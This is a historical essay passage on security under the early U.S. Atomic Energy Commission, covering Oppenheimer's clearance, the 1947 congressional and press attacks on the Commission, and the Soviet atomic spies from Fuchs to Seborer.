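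Four years later, Groves explained the decision in a letter to the Secretary of War. He said he had realized that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. He had nevertheless concluded that Oppenheimer was a loyal American and that his value to the project justified employing him. The 1946 Act directed the Commission to consider loyalty and danger but did not mention a person's usefulness.

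The Army had also learned more since 1942. In August 1943, a month after his clearance, Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between to pass information from the Radiation Laboratory to the Soviet Union. He refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to, and then named Haakon Chevalier, who taught Romance languages at Berkeley. The National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets. But a later reviewer could hold Oppenheimer's reluctance against him, and Groves had not known about it when he cleared him.

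The Commission kept Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, but it was poorly placed to judge him impartially. Lilienthal was awaiting Senate confirmation, and news of Oppenheimer's file could have wrecked his chances. The two men who vouched for Oppenheimer knew him well, but they had worked with him during the war despite knowing about his past, so if he was a security risk, they had missed it too.

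Lilienthal also refused to give the files on Oppenheimer and his brother to Hickenlooper, who had asked for them soon after becoming chairman of the Joint Committee, according to *Notes for Chapter Ten*, source notes for the history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. The refusal protected Oppenheimer's privacy, but it also left the Commission without an outside check on a decision in which it had a strong interest.

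Oppenheimer's clearance came into question again in December 1953, when the Commission suspended it. This time he received the allegations against him and notice of his right to a hearing, according to the Commission's *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Groves testified at that hearing, whose full record is in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. A lawyer asked him whether he would clear Oppenheimer now.

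Groves said he took "endanger" in the Act to mean a reasonable presumption that the person might be a danger. A remote or far-fetched possibility would not count, but a chance of 5 or 10 percent would. He also thought the law did not allow considering a person's past service or usefulness, however important the person was. On that reading, Groves said he would not clear Oppenheimer, mainly because of his past associations.

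Suppose an official in 1943 thought a physicist had a 5 percent chance of betraying the project, and that losing him would delay the bomb by six months. Under Groves's wartime approach, the official could reasonably clear him. But the 5 percent risk would be enough to exclude him under Groves's reading of the Act, regardless of the delay. So the physicist could lose his clearance even though nobody had learned anything new about him.

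This was only Groves's interpretation, given seven years after the Commission had allowed Oppenheimer to stay. The Act did not set a percentage. It required the Commission to determine that access would not endanger the country, and someone could argue that losing an irreplaceable weapons scientist would endanger it too. But even if Groves read the law too strictly, his testimony undermines the idea that anyone who failed a re-investigation must have fooled the Army, because he had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations and accepted the risk.

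### The complaint that the Commission was too lax

In June 1947 Representative J. Parnell Thomas of New Jersey wrote in *Liberty* magazine that the Clinton Laboratories, the research center at Oak Ridge, were "heavily infested" with "Communist suspects." He wanted Congress to repeal the 1946 Act and give the program back to the Army.

The Joint Committee sent two investigators to check. They did not find the glaring failures Thomas had described, but they concluded that about fifteen laboratory employees should lose their jobs for security reasons. Lilienthal could answer that these problems dated from Groves's time. This was a good answer about the hiring of inherited staff, and it especially damaged Thomas's proposal to return the program to the Army, because it meant the Army had let these people in.

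It did less to explain why they were still there in June. Groves had warned Lilienthal seven months earlier, and the Commission had been able to withdraw their access since January. It did not settle many of the hardest cases until July and August. The FBI's backlog and the lack of written criteria explain part of the delay, but the Commission was responsible for writing the criteria.

Hickenlooper's complaint was about new appointments. While the Senate was considering the nominations, he told Forrestal that Lilienthal had chosen important staff without consulting the FBI's files. He had also asked why the Commission could not find people who were "above suspicion." The first point was reasonable, since the carry-over clause did not cover senior officials who had never worked for the District. The second set an impossible standard, because some of the reports that worried him contained vague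 or unsupported claims about Communist "associations," and almost anyone could become the subject of such a claim.

### The complaint about evidence that people could not see

Lilienthal dreaded having "to play God" by judging people on FBI reports that gave only one side. He thought refusing a physicist a clearance was like giving him a police record, which under the Constitution only an open court could do. The FBI would not tell the Commission who its sources were, so the Commissioners often could not judge how far to trust the allegations in its reports.

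An extreme example is an April 1947 report in Oppenheimer's FBI file. According to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, it passed on a twelve-year-old boy's claim that a man in atomic bomb work had said he had already told Russia everything. An official who didn't know the source could have taken the claim for evidence of treason.

The main argument for secrecy was that naming informants could expose them and discourage others from talking. Alexander and Finley supported giving people a chance to reply, but warned that hearings might go far beyond normal government practice and compromise the FBI's sources. Secretary of War Patterson wanted a law that would let the Commission and the armed services dismiss employees summarily on national security grounds. The Commission reluctantly agreed to support it, but insisted on its right to have such dismissals reviewed.

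Alexander and Finley's finding of "substantial justice" is some reassurance that officials were careful with the reports, but less that the reports were true. A conscientious official can reach the wrong decision from a false report, and the person best able to correct it had often not seen it. The Commission could have given people a summary of the allegations without naming the informants. That would not have exposed every lie, but it would have let an employee explain that the Communist in the report was a cousin he had not seen in ten years, or another man with the same name.

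## Who answered for security during the first eight months

The Atomic Energy Commission was legally responsible for security from the moment it took over, and it accepted this. In its first report to Congress, on 31 January 1947, it said it had been in "responsible control" for about four weeks (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). Its practical control was much weaker. It had no permanent director of security until August, and most of the people who carried out its orders had worked for Groves. When congressmen and newspapers accused it of losing secrets that summer, most of the failures they meant dated from the Army's time, but some were the Commission's own.

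### Army staff and empty posts

On 21 January Wilson gave the Commissioners a list of candidates for director of security. They let him approach the top candidate and hire Thomas Jones, who had been Groves's security officer at Los Alamos, as a special assistant. The top candidate declined in late March, and Jones, who had little experience of high-level administration, became acting director. He brought together a panel of the District's former security officers to draft a security manual.

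The field offices were even shorter of permanent managers. Lilienthal wanted five managers with broad authority to run the program from the sites, but Hewlett and Duncan report that only the New York manager was at work by early June. William Webster, a utility executive who toured the sites for Wilson, reported in May that Los Alamos was still a mess and that Hanford and Chicago were very weak under temporary military officers.

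Oak Ridge did not get a manager until mid-September. Until then Walter J. Williams, a retired Army colonel who had directed production for Groves, oversaw it as well as production everywhere else. In the last three days of February he dealt with a dozen matters, including the price of radioisotopes, a labor dispute and the hiring of forty guards for Hanford.

He had few people in Washington to help him. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) lists 4,133 direct employees and more than 900 servicemen at the end of May. Fewer than 200 of the employees worked at headquarters.

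People at the sites did not always agree on whose orders still applied. In March the physicist Eugene Wigner, who helped direct the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, was running experiments with a critical mass of uranium-235, enough to sustain a chain reaction. An Army colonel on Williams's staff warned him that he was violating Groves's August 1946 order that laboratories submit such experiments for approval. Wigner thought the order had lapsed, and said he took his orders from Monsanto, which ran the laboratory. The work stopped only after Williams called Wilson in Washington. The dispute was about safety, but a security officer enforcing one of Groves's rules could have met the same objection.

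Congress was partly responsible for the vacancies. In March Hickenlooper complained that the Commission was paying its senior staff too much. Several good candidates for field manager would not take the job for the $14,000 maximum, but Wilson was reluctant to bring up salaries again. He did so in July, and Hickenlooper accepted a letter explaining why the Commission had to offer more.

### The confirmation fight

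The fight over the nominations began with an old grudge. Lilienthal had stopped Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee from controlling appointments at the Tennessee Valley Authority. McKellar did not belong to the Joint Committee, but Hickenlooper let him question witnesses. McKellar spent weeks trying to prove that Lilienthal had been at the center of a Communist cell in the agency, a charge a House committee had rejected years before.

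McKellar was a Democrat, but leading Republicans, whose party had spent fourteen years in the minority, soon joined the attack. In a statement on 9 February, Senator Styles Bridges called Lilienthal an extreme New Dealer who was sympathetic to Russia. On 21 February Robert Taft, who chaired the party's policy committee and was a leading contender for its presidential nomination, called him a "typical power-hungry bureaucrat" who was too soft on communism.

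Lilienthal had also used security against the Army. He was tired of hearing hints that secrets were safer with the Army, and on the second day of the hearings he complained of "some serious authorized breaches of security." He meant the Smyth report, an account of the bomb project that the Army had released shortly after Hiroshima. The complaint was unfair, because the report disclosed only what the government could not reasonably have kept secret. His remark offended Groves and also Conant, who had supervised the writing of the report.

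The Republicans were divided. On 10 March the Joint Committee's senators voted eight to one for Lilienthal, with only John Bricker of Ohio against. When the full Senate began its debate two weeks later, Hickenlooper and two other prominent Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and William Knowland, defended him. Bricker moved to return the nominations to the committee and have the FBI investigate all the Commission's officers and employees, including the Commissioners. Senator Homer Capehart suggested giving the whole program back to the Army. Taft was receptive, and said the Army had had to finish the Panama Canal after civilians tried to build it.

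An informal count on the night of 2 April showed a slight majority for Bricker's motion. Vandenberg spoke in support of Lilienthal the next day, and the motion failed. The Senate confirmed the nominees six days later, by 50 to 31.

In Hewlett and Duncan's account of the debate, no opponent pointed to a secret the Commission had lost. The opponents argued mostly about the Tennessee Valley Authority in the 1930s and Lilienthal's views on government, and Bricker also raised the FBI's files on the staff. Security had become a party issue before anyone had much evidence of how the Commission was handling it.

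The fight also took time the Commissioners needed for their work. By 4 February Lilienthal was so exhausted that he had to lie down in his office from time to time. On 3 April he was starting to tell Truman how the Commission would deal with the shortage of usable bombs when an aide came in with the result of the vote on Bricker's motion. Lilienthal lost track of what he was saying, and the two men did not return to the subject until 16 April.

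But the fight does not fully explain why the Commission had no director of security, because the post stayed vacant for almost four months after the Senate had voted. Admiral John E. Gingrich eventually filled it, months after Strauss had suggested him.

### Thomas's articles and the inspection of Oak Ridge

The next attack on the Commission came less than two months after its confirmation. It began with two articles, according to the notes to Hewlett and Duncan's history, which the Department of Energy has published online. In one of them, "Russia Grabs Our Inventions," published in *American* magazine in late May, Representative Thomas charged that the Russians could now get most of the Army's secret atomic patents from the Patent Office.

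If the figures in the Commission's July report are right, Thomas's "most" was badly wrong. The Commission had declassified about 200 patent applications, a small fraction of the total, which covered instruments, chemicals and other things that no longer had a special use in atomic work. Just over ten of these had become patents. The great majority of all the applications contained restricted data, and officials were still handling them under secrecy procedures.

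On 5 June Hickenlooper learned that *Liberty* was about to publish the second article, "Reds in Our Atom-Bomb Plants," on Communist suspects at Oak Ridge. Thomas said he had gathered his information there in February, on a visit with Robert Stripling, an investigator for the House Un-American Activities Committee.

That visit was itself a security failure under the Commission. Somebody had apparently let the two men see the files on doubtful employees, and Lilienthal found out only four months later. Williams never had time to establish exactly how it happened. He warned Wilson that the Commission had to put its own people into key jobs in the field, or its military and congressional opponents might destroy it. From then on, members of Congress needed Washington's permission to visit a site and could not bring anyone with them.

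Hickenlooper sent two of his own investigators, David Teeple and William Sheehy, to check the article. They wanted about fifteen laboratory employees dismissed, found too few guards, and recommended replacing the run-down wartime fences and control posts. They also considered the shabby buildings of the Clinton Laboratories a fire hazard.

Lilienthal answered that the Commission had inherited all these defects from Groves. This was probably true of the fences, since a wartime fence that was falling down in June had probably been in poor shape in December. It is a weaker excuse for the shortage of guards, because the Commission had five months to hire more and had done so for Hanford in February.

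After the inspection, Wilson hurried to appoint Bernard Menke, another former District security officer, as security director for Oak Ridge and told him to tighten up operations.

### The *Sun* story

On Wednesday, 9 July, the *New York Sun* reported in banner headlines that someone had stolen "highly secret data on the atomic bomb" from Oak Ridge. The reporter, Robert Nellor, predicted that the case would rival the Canadian spy affair of 1946 and lead to a "total reorganization" of the program. Hewlett and Duncan suspect that he had combined Thomas's article with bits of information about the theft by the two Los Alamos sergeants and gossip about the Joint Committee's worries.

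Hickenlooper denied that there had been a theft at Oak Ridge, but to correct the story he had to reveal a real one at Los Alamos. The Charlotte News, a North Carolina paper, carried both stories on its front page that day. By Thursday, newspapers hostile to the Commission were reporting two thefts of atomic secrets.

*Sun Stroke*, an editorial in The Harvard Crimson that Friday, pointed out that soldiers had taken the papers while the Army fully controlled security. It also said the false impression might last, because corrections never get such large headlines. But it went too far in claiming that the facts "rather completely" vindicated the Commission.

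An unnamed senior official insisted to reporters that secret documents were missing at Oak Ridge. Lilienthal said only that nothing important had been taken, which did little to refute the claim. Menke seemed reluctant to deny that any documents were missing, with good reason, since Oak Ridge held hundreds of thousands of classified documents. The official turned out to be right, as Oak Ridge was one of the sites that could not account for all their documents.

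### The break with Groves

On the evening of 11 July, one of Groves's officers called on Jones and on Joseph Volpe, a Commission lawyer who had once been Groves's special assistant. The officer demanded to know when the Commission had learned of the Los Alamos theft and why the government had taken so long to prosecute. Volpe, annoyed, asked whether the officer had learned anything about disappearing documents when he was stationed at Oak Ridge.

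Groves met the Commissioners on 14 July, at a special session of the Military Liaison Committee that he had requested. He said he was due to appear before the Joint Committee and needed the facts. He proposed a joint statement that no weapon information had got out, which he hoped would stop the press from turning him and the Commission against each other. Lilienthal left convinced that Groves had been talking to Thomas and the newspapers.

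That afternoon the Commissioners and General Brereton, the Liaison Committee's chairman, went to see Secretary of War Patterson. Lilienthal said that the Commissioners could no longer work with Groves and that the Army would have to replace him on the committee. Patterson asked to wait a few days, until the congressional investigations at Oak Ridge were over.

Lilienthal's suspicion was plausible, but Hewlett and Duncan give no proof of it beyond his impression from the meeting. Groves had a legitimate reason to ask questions, since the theft had happened under his command and senators were about to question him. The Commission could also legitimately want him gone, because he was judging its handling of problems his own organization had left behind and so had a stake in the conclusion.

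Groves did not acknowledge the quarrel publicly. The Congressional Archives' *General Groves Disclaims Atomic Dissension* (1947) is a catalog entry for his statement responding to the theft reports. It is dated 22 July, eight days after the Commission asked Patterson to remove him. He was still on the Liaison Committee in mid-August.

### The session of 22 July and Gingrich's appointment

On 22 July some members of the Joint Committee wanted to know at once what the Commission had done about the defects at Oak Ridge. Lilienthal insisted on reading a prepared statement first. He blamed the Army for the "lax security conditions" and argued that most of the press stories were distorted accounts of gaps the Commission's own staff had found. The session calmed the committee, and the sensational stories stopped for a while.

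In the first week of August, after a summer of complaints that civilians could not keep secrets, the Commission finally appointed Admiral Gingrich director of security and intelligence. He had been an aide to Forrestal and assistant chief of naval operations, and the Commissioners hoped that his standing would protect them and help him build a permanent security organization.

### Who was at fault

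Most of the summer's accusations concerned things that had happened before the Commission took over, or that may not have happened at all.

| Allegation | When it happened | When it came to light | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret patents were open to the Russians | Nobody established that they were | May 1947 | Thomas blamed the Patent Office |
| Sergeants took papers from Los Alamos | March 1946 | April 1947 | Hostile newspapers blamed the Commission |
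| Somebody stole bomb data from Oak Ridge | Nobody established a theft | July 1947 | The *Sun* blamed the Commission |
| Communist suspects worked at Oak Ridge | Under the Army, according to Lilienthal, and still in June 1947 | June 1947, though Groves had given a general warning in November 1946 | Thomas blamed the Commission; Lilienthal blamed Groves |
| Oak Ridge had poor fences and too few guards | Before January 1947 and after | June 1947 | Lilienthal blamed Groves |
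| Thomas and Stripling saw personnel files | February 1947 | June 1947 | Commission officials suspected the Army |
| Documents were missing | Some before January 1947, some after | By July 1947 | Hostile newspapers blamed the Commission; Lilienthal blamed the Army |

The dates support Lilienthal on the only proven theft. They also support him on the condition of Oak Ridge and on the older documents.

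The missing documents written after 1 January are much harder for him to explain. The Commission could not have reconstructed years of Army records in a few months, but it could have had clerks log each new paper from the day it took over. Hewlett and Duncan do not say how many of these newer papers were missing, and there may have been few, but the Army's failure to make an inventory in 1946 does not explain why they were missing.

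The Commission had also chosen to keep the Army's system. It told Congress in its July report that it had "immediately issued instructions" in January to continue that system "in full force." The report has the same date as Lilienthal's statement to the Joint Committee about lax conditions. If both accounts are true, the Commission had kept a lax system running for more than six months.

By then the Commission had carried out more than 400 inspections of its facilities and ordered a thorough inventory of classified technical documents. The FBI had investigated some 6,500 applicants and re-investigated about 1,500 people whom the Army had cleared. But the program employed more than 41,000 people, so most of the re-investigations were probably still to come, even if many employees never needed a clearance.

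Thomas was therefore right that security at Oak Ridge needed attention, but that did not justify returning the program to the Army. The Army had built the fences, and its former officers were still running much of the site, so his remedy would have left the same people in charge of the files.

The demand for military control also came before the evidence for it. Hewlett and Duncan count six bills before Congress that summer. They describe them in one place as bills to return the program to the Army and in another as bills to reorganize the Commission. The second description may fit some of them better, since one sponsor was Knowland, who had defended Lilienthal in the Senate. Members had introduced all six between 13 March and 25 April. The FBI did not tell Jones about the missing Los Alamos papers until 30 April, and Thomas's first article came out about a month later.

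## Soviet espionage before, during and after the transfer

The spies who gave the Soviet Union its most valuable American atomic secrets worked inside the Army's program and had left it before the Commission took over on 1 January 1947. British and American investigators identified the most damaging of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, in 1949, more than two and a half years after the transfer. The Commission also let Fuchs back into the country for a conference in November 1947 and gave a headquarters pass to Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was spying for the Soviet Union.

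### What counts as espionage

Espionage means secretly collecting protected information for a foreign power, or passing it to one. It differs from a loss, in which the keeper of a document cannot find it, and from carelessness, such as leaving a safe open overnight. The soldiers who took photographs home from Los Alamos as souvenirs broke the law, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that they had not helped the Soviet project.

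Counting papers is a poor way to find spies, because they can copy or memorize a report and leave the original in the file. In June 1944 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a paper he had written about a uranium plant, and five years later the Commission still had a copy. A complete inventory in 1947 would not have revealed that he had passed it on.

### How Fuchs joined the American project

Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany, went into hiding when the Nazis began hunting Communists in 1933, and escaped to Britain. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited him for the British bomb project. The British government knew by then that Gestapo reports had named Fuchs as a Communist, but had no way to check them. *What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, the British security service, had concerns about him, but Peierls vouched for him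 and he got his clearance.

When Fuchs learned what the work was for, he decided to inform the Soviet Union and found a contact through a Communist acquaintance. From 1942 he met Soviet agents every two or three months.

Klaus Fuchs arrived in New York in December 1943 with a group of British scientists. British officials had certified to the Manhattan Engineer District that he could be trusted. The District did not ask what evidence they had because, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained, Britain was a sovereign nation. The FBI had agreed in 1943 to leave the project's people alone unless military intelligence asked for its help. When the FBI asked who was in the British group, the District gave it Fuchs's name in March 1944 but never requested an investigation.

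An American investigation might have failed anyway, because Fuchs had spent most of his life in Germany, where nobody could make inquiries during the war. But the British had the Gestapo's allegation on record, and an officer who asked for the evidence behind the certificate might have learned of it.

### What Fuchs knew and passed on

In New York, Fuchs worked with the designers of a gaseous diffusion plant for Oak Ridge. Such a plant pumps uranium gas through thousands of fine barriers, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Karl Cohen, who led the theoretical work on the process at Columbia University, described Fuchs's access in a letter that the Joint Committee printed. The Americans kept the parts of the project separate, but British theorists worked on all of them. Cohen thought that by the end of 1943 Fuchs understood the whole project about as well as the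 most senior Americans did.

Fuchs also attended at least one meeting, chaired by Groves, that reviewed the plant's pumps, valves and barriers. But Manson Benedict, who had helped design the plant, thought Fuchs probably did not know how much uranium-235 it actually produced and might not have known which type of barrier it used.

Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), an article by a historian at the laboratory, explains that scientific staff there had much broader access than other employees. Fuchs could attend technical meetings that brought several divisions together, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. Hans Bethe, who headed his division, said Fuchs "knew everything we did."

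Soviet intelligence lost contact with Klaus Fuchs for several months when he moved to Los Alamos. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, the historian John Earl Haynes says that Fuchs did not know whom to contact there and the Soviets did not know where he had gone. They found him again when he visited his sister. Fuchs's courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, then traveled to New Mexico to collect his reports.

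Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos long enough to learn about plans for the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) recount in *The H-Bomb* that in April 1946 he attended a secret conference there reviewing the wartime work on the weapon. He left in June and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory. Before leaving, he arranged with Gold how a new contact would recognize him in London. Fuchs would stand outside an Underground station on the first Saturday of the month, carrying five books tied with string in one hand and two more in the other.

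In late 1946 Harwell's security officer told MI5 he was worried about Fuchs. MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947, the month the Commission took over in America. Kassimeris and Price write that MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. He later resumed the meetings, and Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* dates his spying from 1942 to 1949.

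### His visit in November 1947

Fuchs returned to the United States on 11 November 1947 as a British delegate to a conference on declassification. The United States, Britain and Canada had shared a great deal of information during the war, and they wanted to follow the same rules in deciding what to release.

The conference was in Washington from 14 to 16 November, although Cohen, who also attended, later told the FBI that it had been in Chicago. Bacher, who attended at least part of every session as a Commissioner, gave those dates in a letter to the Joint Committee after checking by telephone with staff who had the minutes. The Commission also named Washington in its public statement of February 1950. Cohen may have been thinking of Fuchs's visit to Chicago two weeks later.

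On the last day, British and American delegates held a separate meeting to discuss the rules for information on weapons, and Bacher recalled that Fuchs was there. The delegates had agreed to discuss classified information only if all of them already knew it. According to Bacher, they talked mostly about how to interpret words and phrases, and Fuchs heard far less than anyone would have learned in a short stay at Los Alamos.

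Fuchs visited Argonne on 28 November, arriving at 2:50 in the afternoon and leaving at 4:00, according to his pass. A guard took him from the gate to the director's office. The Commission had told the laboratory to give him no restricted data and had cleared him to see two instruments used to study neutrons. The laboratory's scientists had already described both in a physics journal that year.

Bacher and Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, wrote their accounts in the days after Fuchs's arrest, when they had good reason to play down what he had seen. The pass and the published articles support Zinn's account. The evidence about the conference is weaker, because it depends largely on Bacher's memory. Even a discussion of wording could have shown Fuchs which facts the Americans most wanted to protect. He also saw old Los Alamos colleagues at Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,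 where the conference rules did not apply, but there is no evidence that any of them told him secrets.

### How codebreakers identified him

During the war, Soviet intelligence officers in New York reported to Moscow in coded cables. American codebreakers later read parts of them in a project now known as Venona. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, date the cables to 1940–1948. The U.S. government did not release them until 1995.

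The Armed Forces Security Agency, which did the codebreaking by 1950, summarized the atomic cases in a top-secret memorandum, AFSA (1950). Its staff had found an agent with the cover name Rest in messages from June to November 1944. Investigators knew from one of the cables that Rest had handed over a particular technical paper that June. On 29 August 1949 the FBI received the matching paper, written by K. Fuchs, from the Commission.

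This did not prove that Fuchs was Rest, because anyone with a copy could have passed it on. MI5 treated both Fuchs and Peierls as prime suspects and had their telephones tapped and their mail opened. The FBI looked through its own files and found three more reasons to suspect Fuchs:

- His name was in the address book of Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician whom the police had arrested in the 1946 spy affair and the authorities later cleared.
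- It was also on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document.
- His sister, who lived in Massachusetts, had married a former member of the American Communist Party.

On 22 September the FBI told the British that the paper was undoubtedly the one Rest had handed over, and passed on what it knew about Fuchs. Identifying Fuchs therefore took from late August until some time in September. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later told Parliament that the American information had not pointed to any individual, but he was defending MI5 and could not mention the cables.

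The investigators could not use the cables in court without revealing that they could read them, so they needed a confession. Harwell promoted Fuchs about three months before his arrest to keep him from suspecting anything. Fuchs gave the security officers a chance to question him when he told the authorities that his father might move to the Soviet zone of Germany. At first he denied everything, but he confessed on 27 January 1950. British police arrested him on 2 February, and on 1 March he pleaded guilty in a trial that lasted an hour and a half. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

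Congress held its 1949 hearings on the Commission's management before Fuchs was exposed, so the hearings did not cover the worst breach in the program's history.

### May, Greenglass and Pontecorvo

In its 1951 study, the Joint Committee named four "betrayers" who had direct access to atomic secrets: Fuchs, Allan Nunn May, David Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo.

May, a British physicist and secret Communist, worked in Montreal from January 1943 to September 1945 and visited the Chicago laboratory three times. Shortly before the war ended, he gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. He also wrote the Soviets a general report on what he knew about atomic energy. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, exposed him by defecting in 1945 with papers on a spy ring. May confessed in February 1946 and was sentenced to ten years in May, three months before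 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the Commission.

Greenglass worked as an Army machinist at Los Alamos from August 1944 to February 1946. He made molds for the shaped explosives, called lenses, that crushed the bomb's core. His wife told him what the laboratory was building and recruited him for the Soviets at the urging of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass gave Gold sketches of the molds and a list of people who might agree to spy.

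Greenglass was a less useful source than Fuchs. When a Soviet officer asked him for a formula for the lenses, he could not supply it. Gold once collected papers from both men on the same trip. His Soviet superior later sent him back to see Fuchs but told him not to bother with Greenglass.

Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Greenglass. Fuchs described Gold to agents, who arrested Gold in May 1950. Gold told them about Greenglass, whom they arrested in June. Greenglass pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Julius Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, in March 1951.

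Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist, worked on reactors in Canada from 1943 and had secret discussions at the Chicago laboratory in 1944. He moved to Harwell after 1948 and fled to the Soviet Union with his family in September 1950. The Joint Committee admitted that he might not have revealed anything before he left, but still ranked him second to Fuchs, partly because he could tell the Soviets everything he knew once he arrived. The ranking was a reasonable measure of the danger, but it did not show that he had spied while working for the Allies.

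### The spies missing from the 1951 study

At least three more Soviet agents had worked for the Manhattan District. All were American citizens, and two had joined the project through an Army unit that supplied it with technically trained soldiers.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, contacted Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York in October 1944 and gave it a report on Los Alamos. A Soviet officer spelled out Hall's name, instead of using a cover name, in a cable of 12 November 1944. The codebreakers had identified him by 1949, and in August 1950 AFSA reported that the authorities could not yet arrest him because their only evidence was the cables. The Joint Committee's study, published eight months later, omitted him. Either nobody had told the committee's staff about him or they could not publish what they knew.

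Hall may have kept spying after 1946, but the evidence is weak. He went to the University of Chicago, where the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he continued to pass information. If that included American secrets, the Soviets had a source in Chicago during the Commission's first years. But the cable that exposed him dated from 1944, and The Nation reports that he was working on a doctorate in biophysics, which would not normally have required restricted data. He may, however, have known people at Argonne, which still had buildings on the campus in 1947. The FBI questioned him in 1951 and never charged him. In 1997 he said he had felt strongly that an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous.

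George Koval was better trained for the role than any of the others. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in the early 1930s, earned an engineering degree there and joined the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The GRU sent him back to America, where the Army drafted him and, by chance, assigned him to the atomic project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bombs' initiators.

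Koval left the Army in 1946 and later returned to Moscow. The FBI learned only years afterward that he had been a spy. Most historians found out from a Russian award ceremony in 2007. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, President Vladimir Putin may have first heard of him in 2006, when he asked about a portrait in a GRU museum.

Oscar Seborer, an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering, reached Los Alamos in December 1944. His group worked on the circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at the same moment. Carr found no record of what Seborer stole, but thinks his information was worth about as much as Greenglass's, because the laboratory let technicians see only what they needed for their work.

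Seborer is the only one of these men known to have tried to rejoin the program under the Commission. He applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos on 28 May 1947 and withdrew the application a month later. Klehr and Haynes could not find out why. By then the Commission required an FBI investigation of people who would handle secrets. This may have deterred him, although he went on to work at a Navy sonar laboratory, so he was not avoiding secret work altogether.

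Oscar Seborer left the United States in July 1951. The FBI first heard of his spying in 1954 from Jack Childs, its informant among American Communists. A friend of the Seborer family later wrote Childs a note saying that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb," then burned the note.

| Man | Atomic work | Spying | Exposure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Britain 1941–43; United States December 1943–June 1946; Harwell from 1946 | 1942–49 | 1949–50 | Confession and conviction |
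| May | Britain from 1942; Canada 1943–45 | 1945 | 1945–46 | Confession and conviction |
| Greenglass | Los Alamos 1944–46 | Over by 1946 | 1950 | Guilty plea and testimony |
| Pontecorvo | Canada 1943–48; then Harwell | Unproven before his flight | September 1950 | Flight to the Soviet Union |
| Hall | Los Alamos 1944–46 | From October 1944; unproven after 1946 | To codebreakers by 1949; to the public in 1995 | Decrypted cables |
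| Koval | Oak Ridge and Dayton, until 1946 | During his Army service | To the public in 2007 | Russian state honor |
| Seborer | Oak Ridge; Los Alamos December 1944–46 | During the war | To the FBI in 1954–55; to the public in 2019 | FBI informant and notes from KGB files |

### Donald Maclean's pass

Maclean had worked for Soviet intelligence since the 1930s and served at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. From early 1947 he was British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, through which the United States, Britain and Canada managed their atomic cooperation. He saw estimates of how much uranium ore the three countries had and would need, and he took part in the same declassification conference as Fuchs. The Commission gave him a pass that let him move around its headquarters without an escort.

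Maclean's job did not involve designing weapons or plants, but ore figures could have helped Soviet planners estimate how many bombs the Americans could build. That number was so secret that Truman would not keep it in the White House files. It is unclear how much Maclean passed on. The Commission itself was at fault for giving him an unescorted pass, because it could have required an escort for a foreign diplomat without knowing he was a spy.

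Maclean disappeared in May 1951, a month after the Joint Committee published its study. He had fled to the Soviet Union, which had still not admitted by 1955 that he was there.

### Cases without proof

The Joint Committee listed several allegations separately because nobody had proved them in court. One concerned Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked on the project at Columbia and then in Chicago. Historians now have a stronger case against him. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Hiskey was already working for the GRU when another Soviet agency tried to recruit him. FBI agents saw him meet a GRU officer, and the Army removed him from the project by calling him up as a reserve officer and posting him to rural Canada.

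The evidence against Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, is much weaker. Agents watched him have lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a diplomat, and the project dismissed him. Kamen said they had discussed only nuclear medicine, and Haynes accepts that this may be true.

In the early 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers published memoirs about an agent at Los Alamos called Perseus, who probably never existed. Klehr and Haynes think Soviet and Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and not yet publicly exposed.

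### The claim that spying stopped in mid-1946

The Joint Committee wrote in its study that investigators had reported "no successful act of atomic espionage" against the United States from mid-1946 onward. It added that the British program had suffered later breaches through Fuchs and Pontecorvo. The 1946 Act created both the committee and the Commission, so the committee had an interest in concluding that the spying ended when the Act passed.

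The claim has held up fairly well for spies inside American plants and laboratories. Evidence that has come out since then is mostly about additional wartime spies. But in 1951 the lack of reports was a poor reason to believe the claim, because Koval and Seborer had both already spied successfully and nobody had publicly reported either of them.

The Act does not explain the timing, because most of the known spies would have lost their access in 1946 even if Congress had kept the program under the Army. Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were soldiers who left as the Army shrank after the war, and Fuchs left with the British scientists. The Army also ran the program for the first five months of the clean period, because the Commission did not take over until January.

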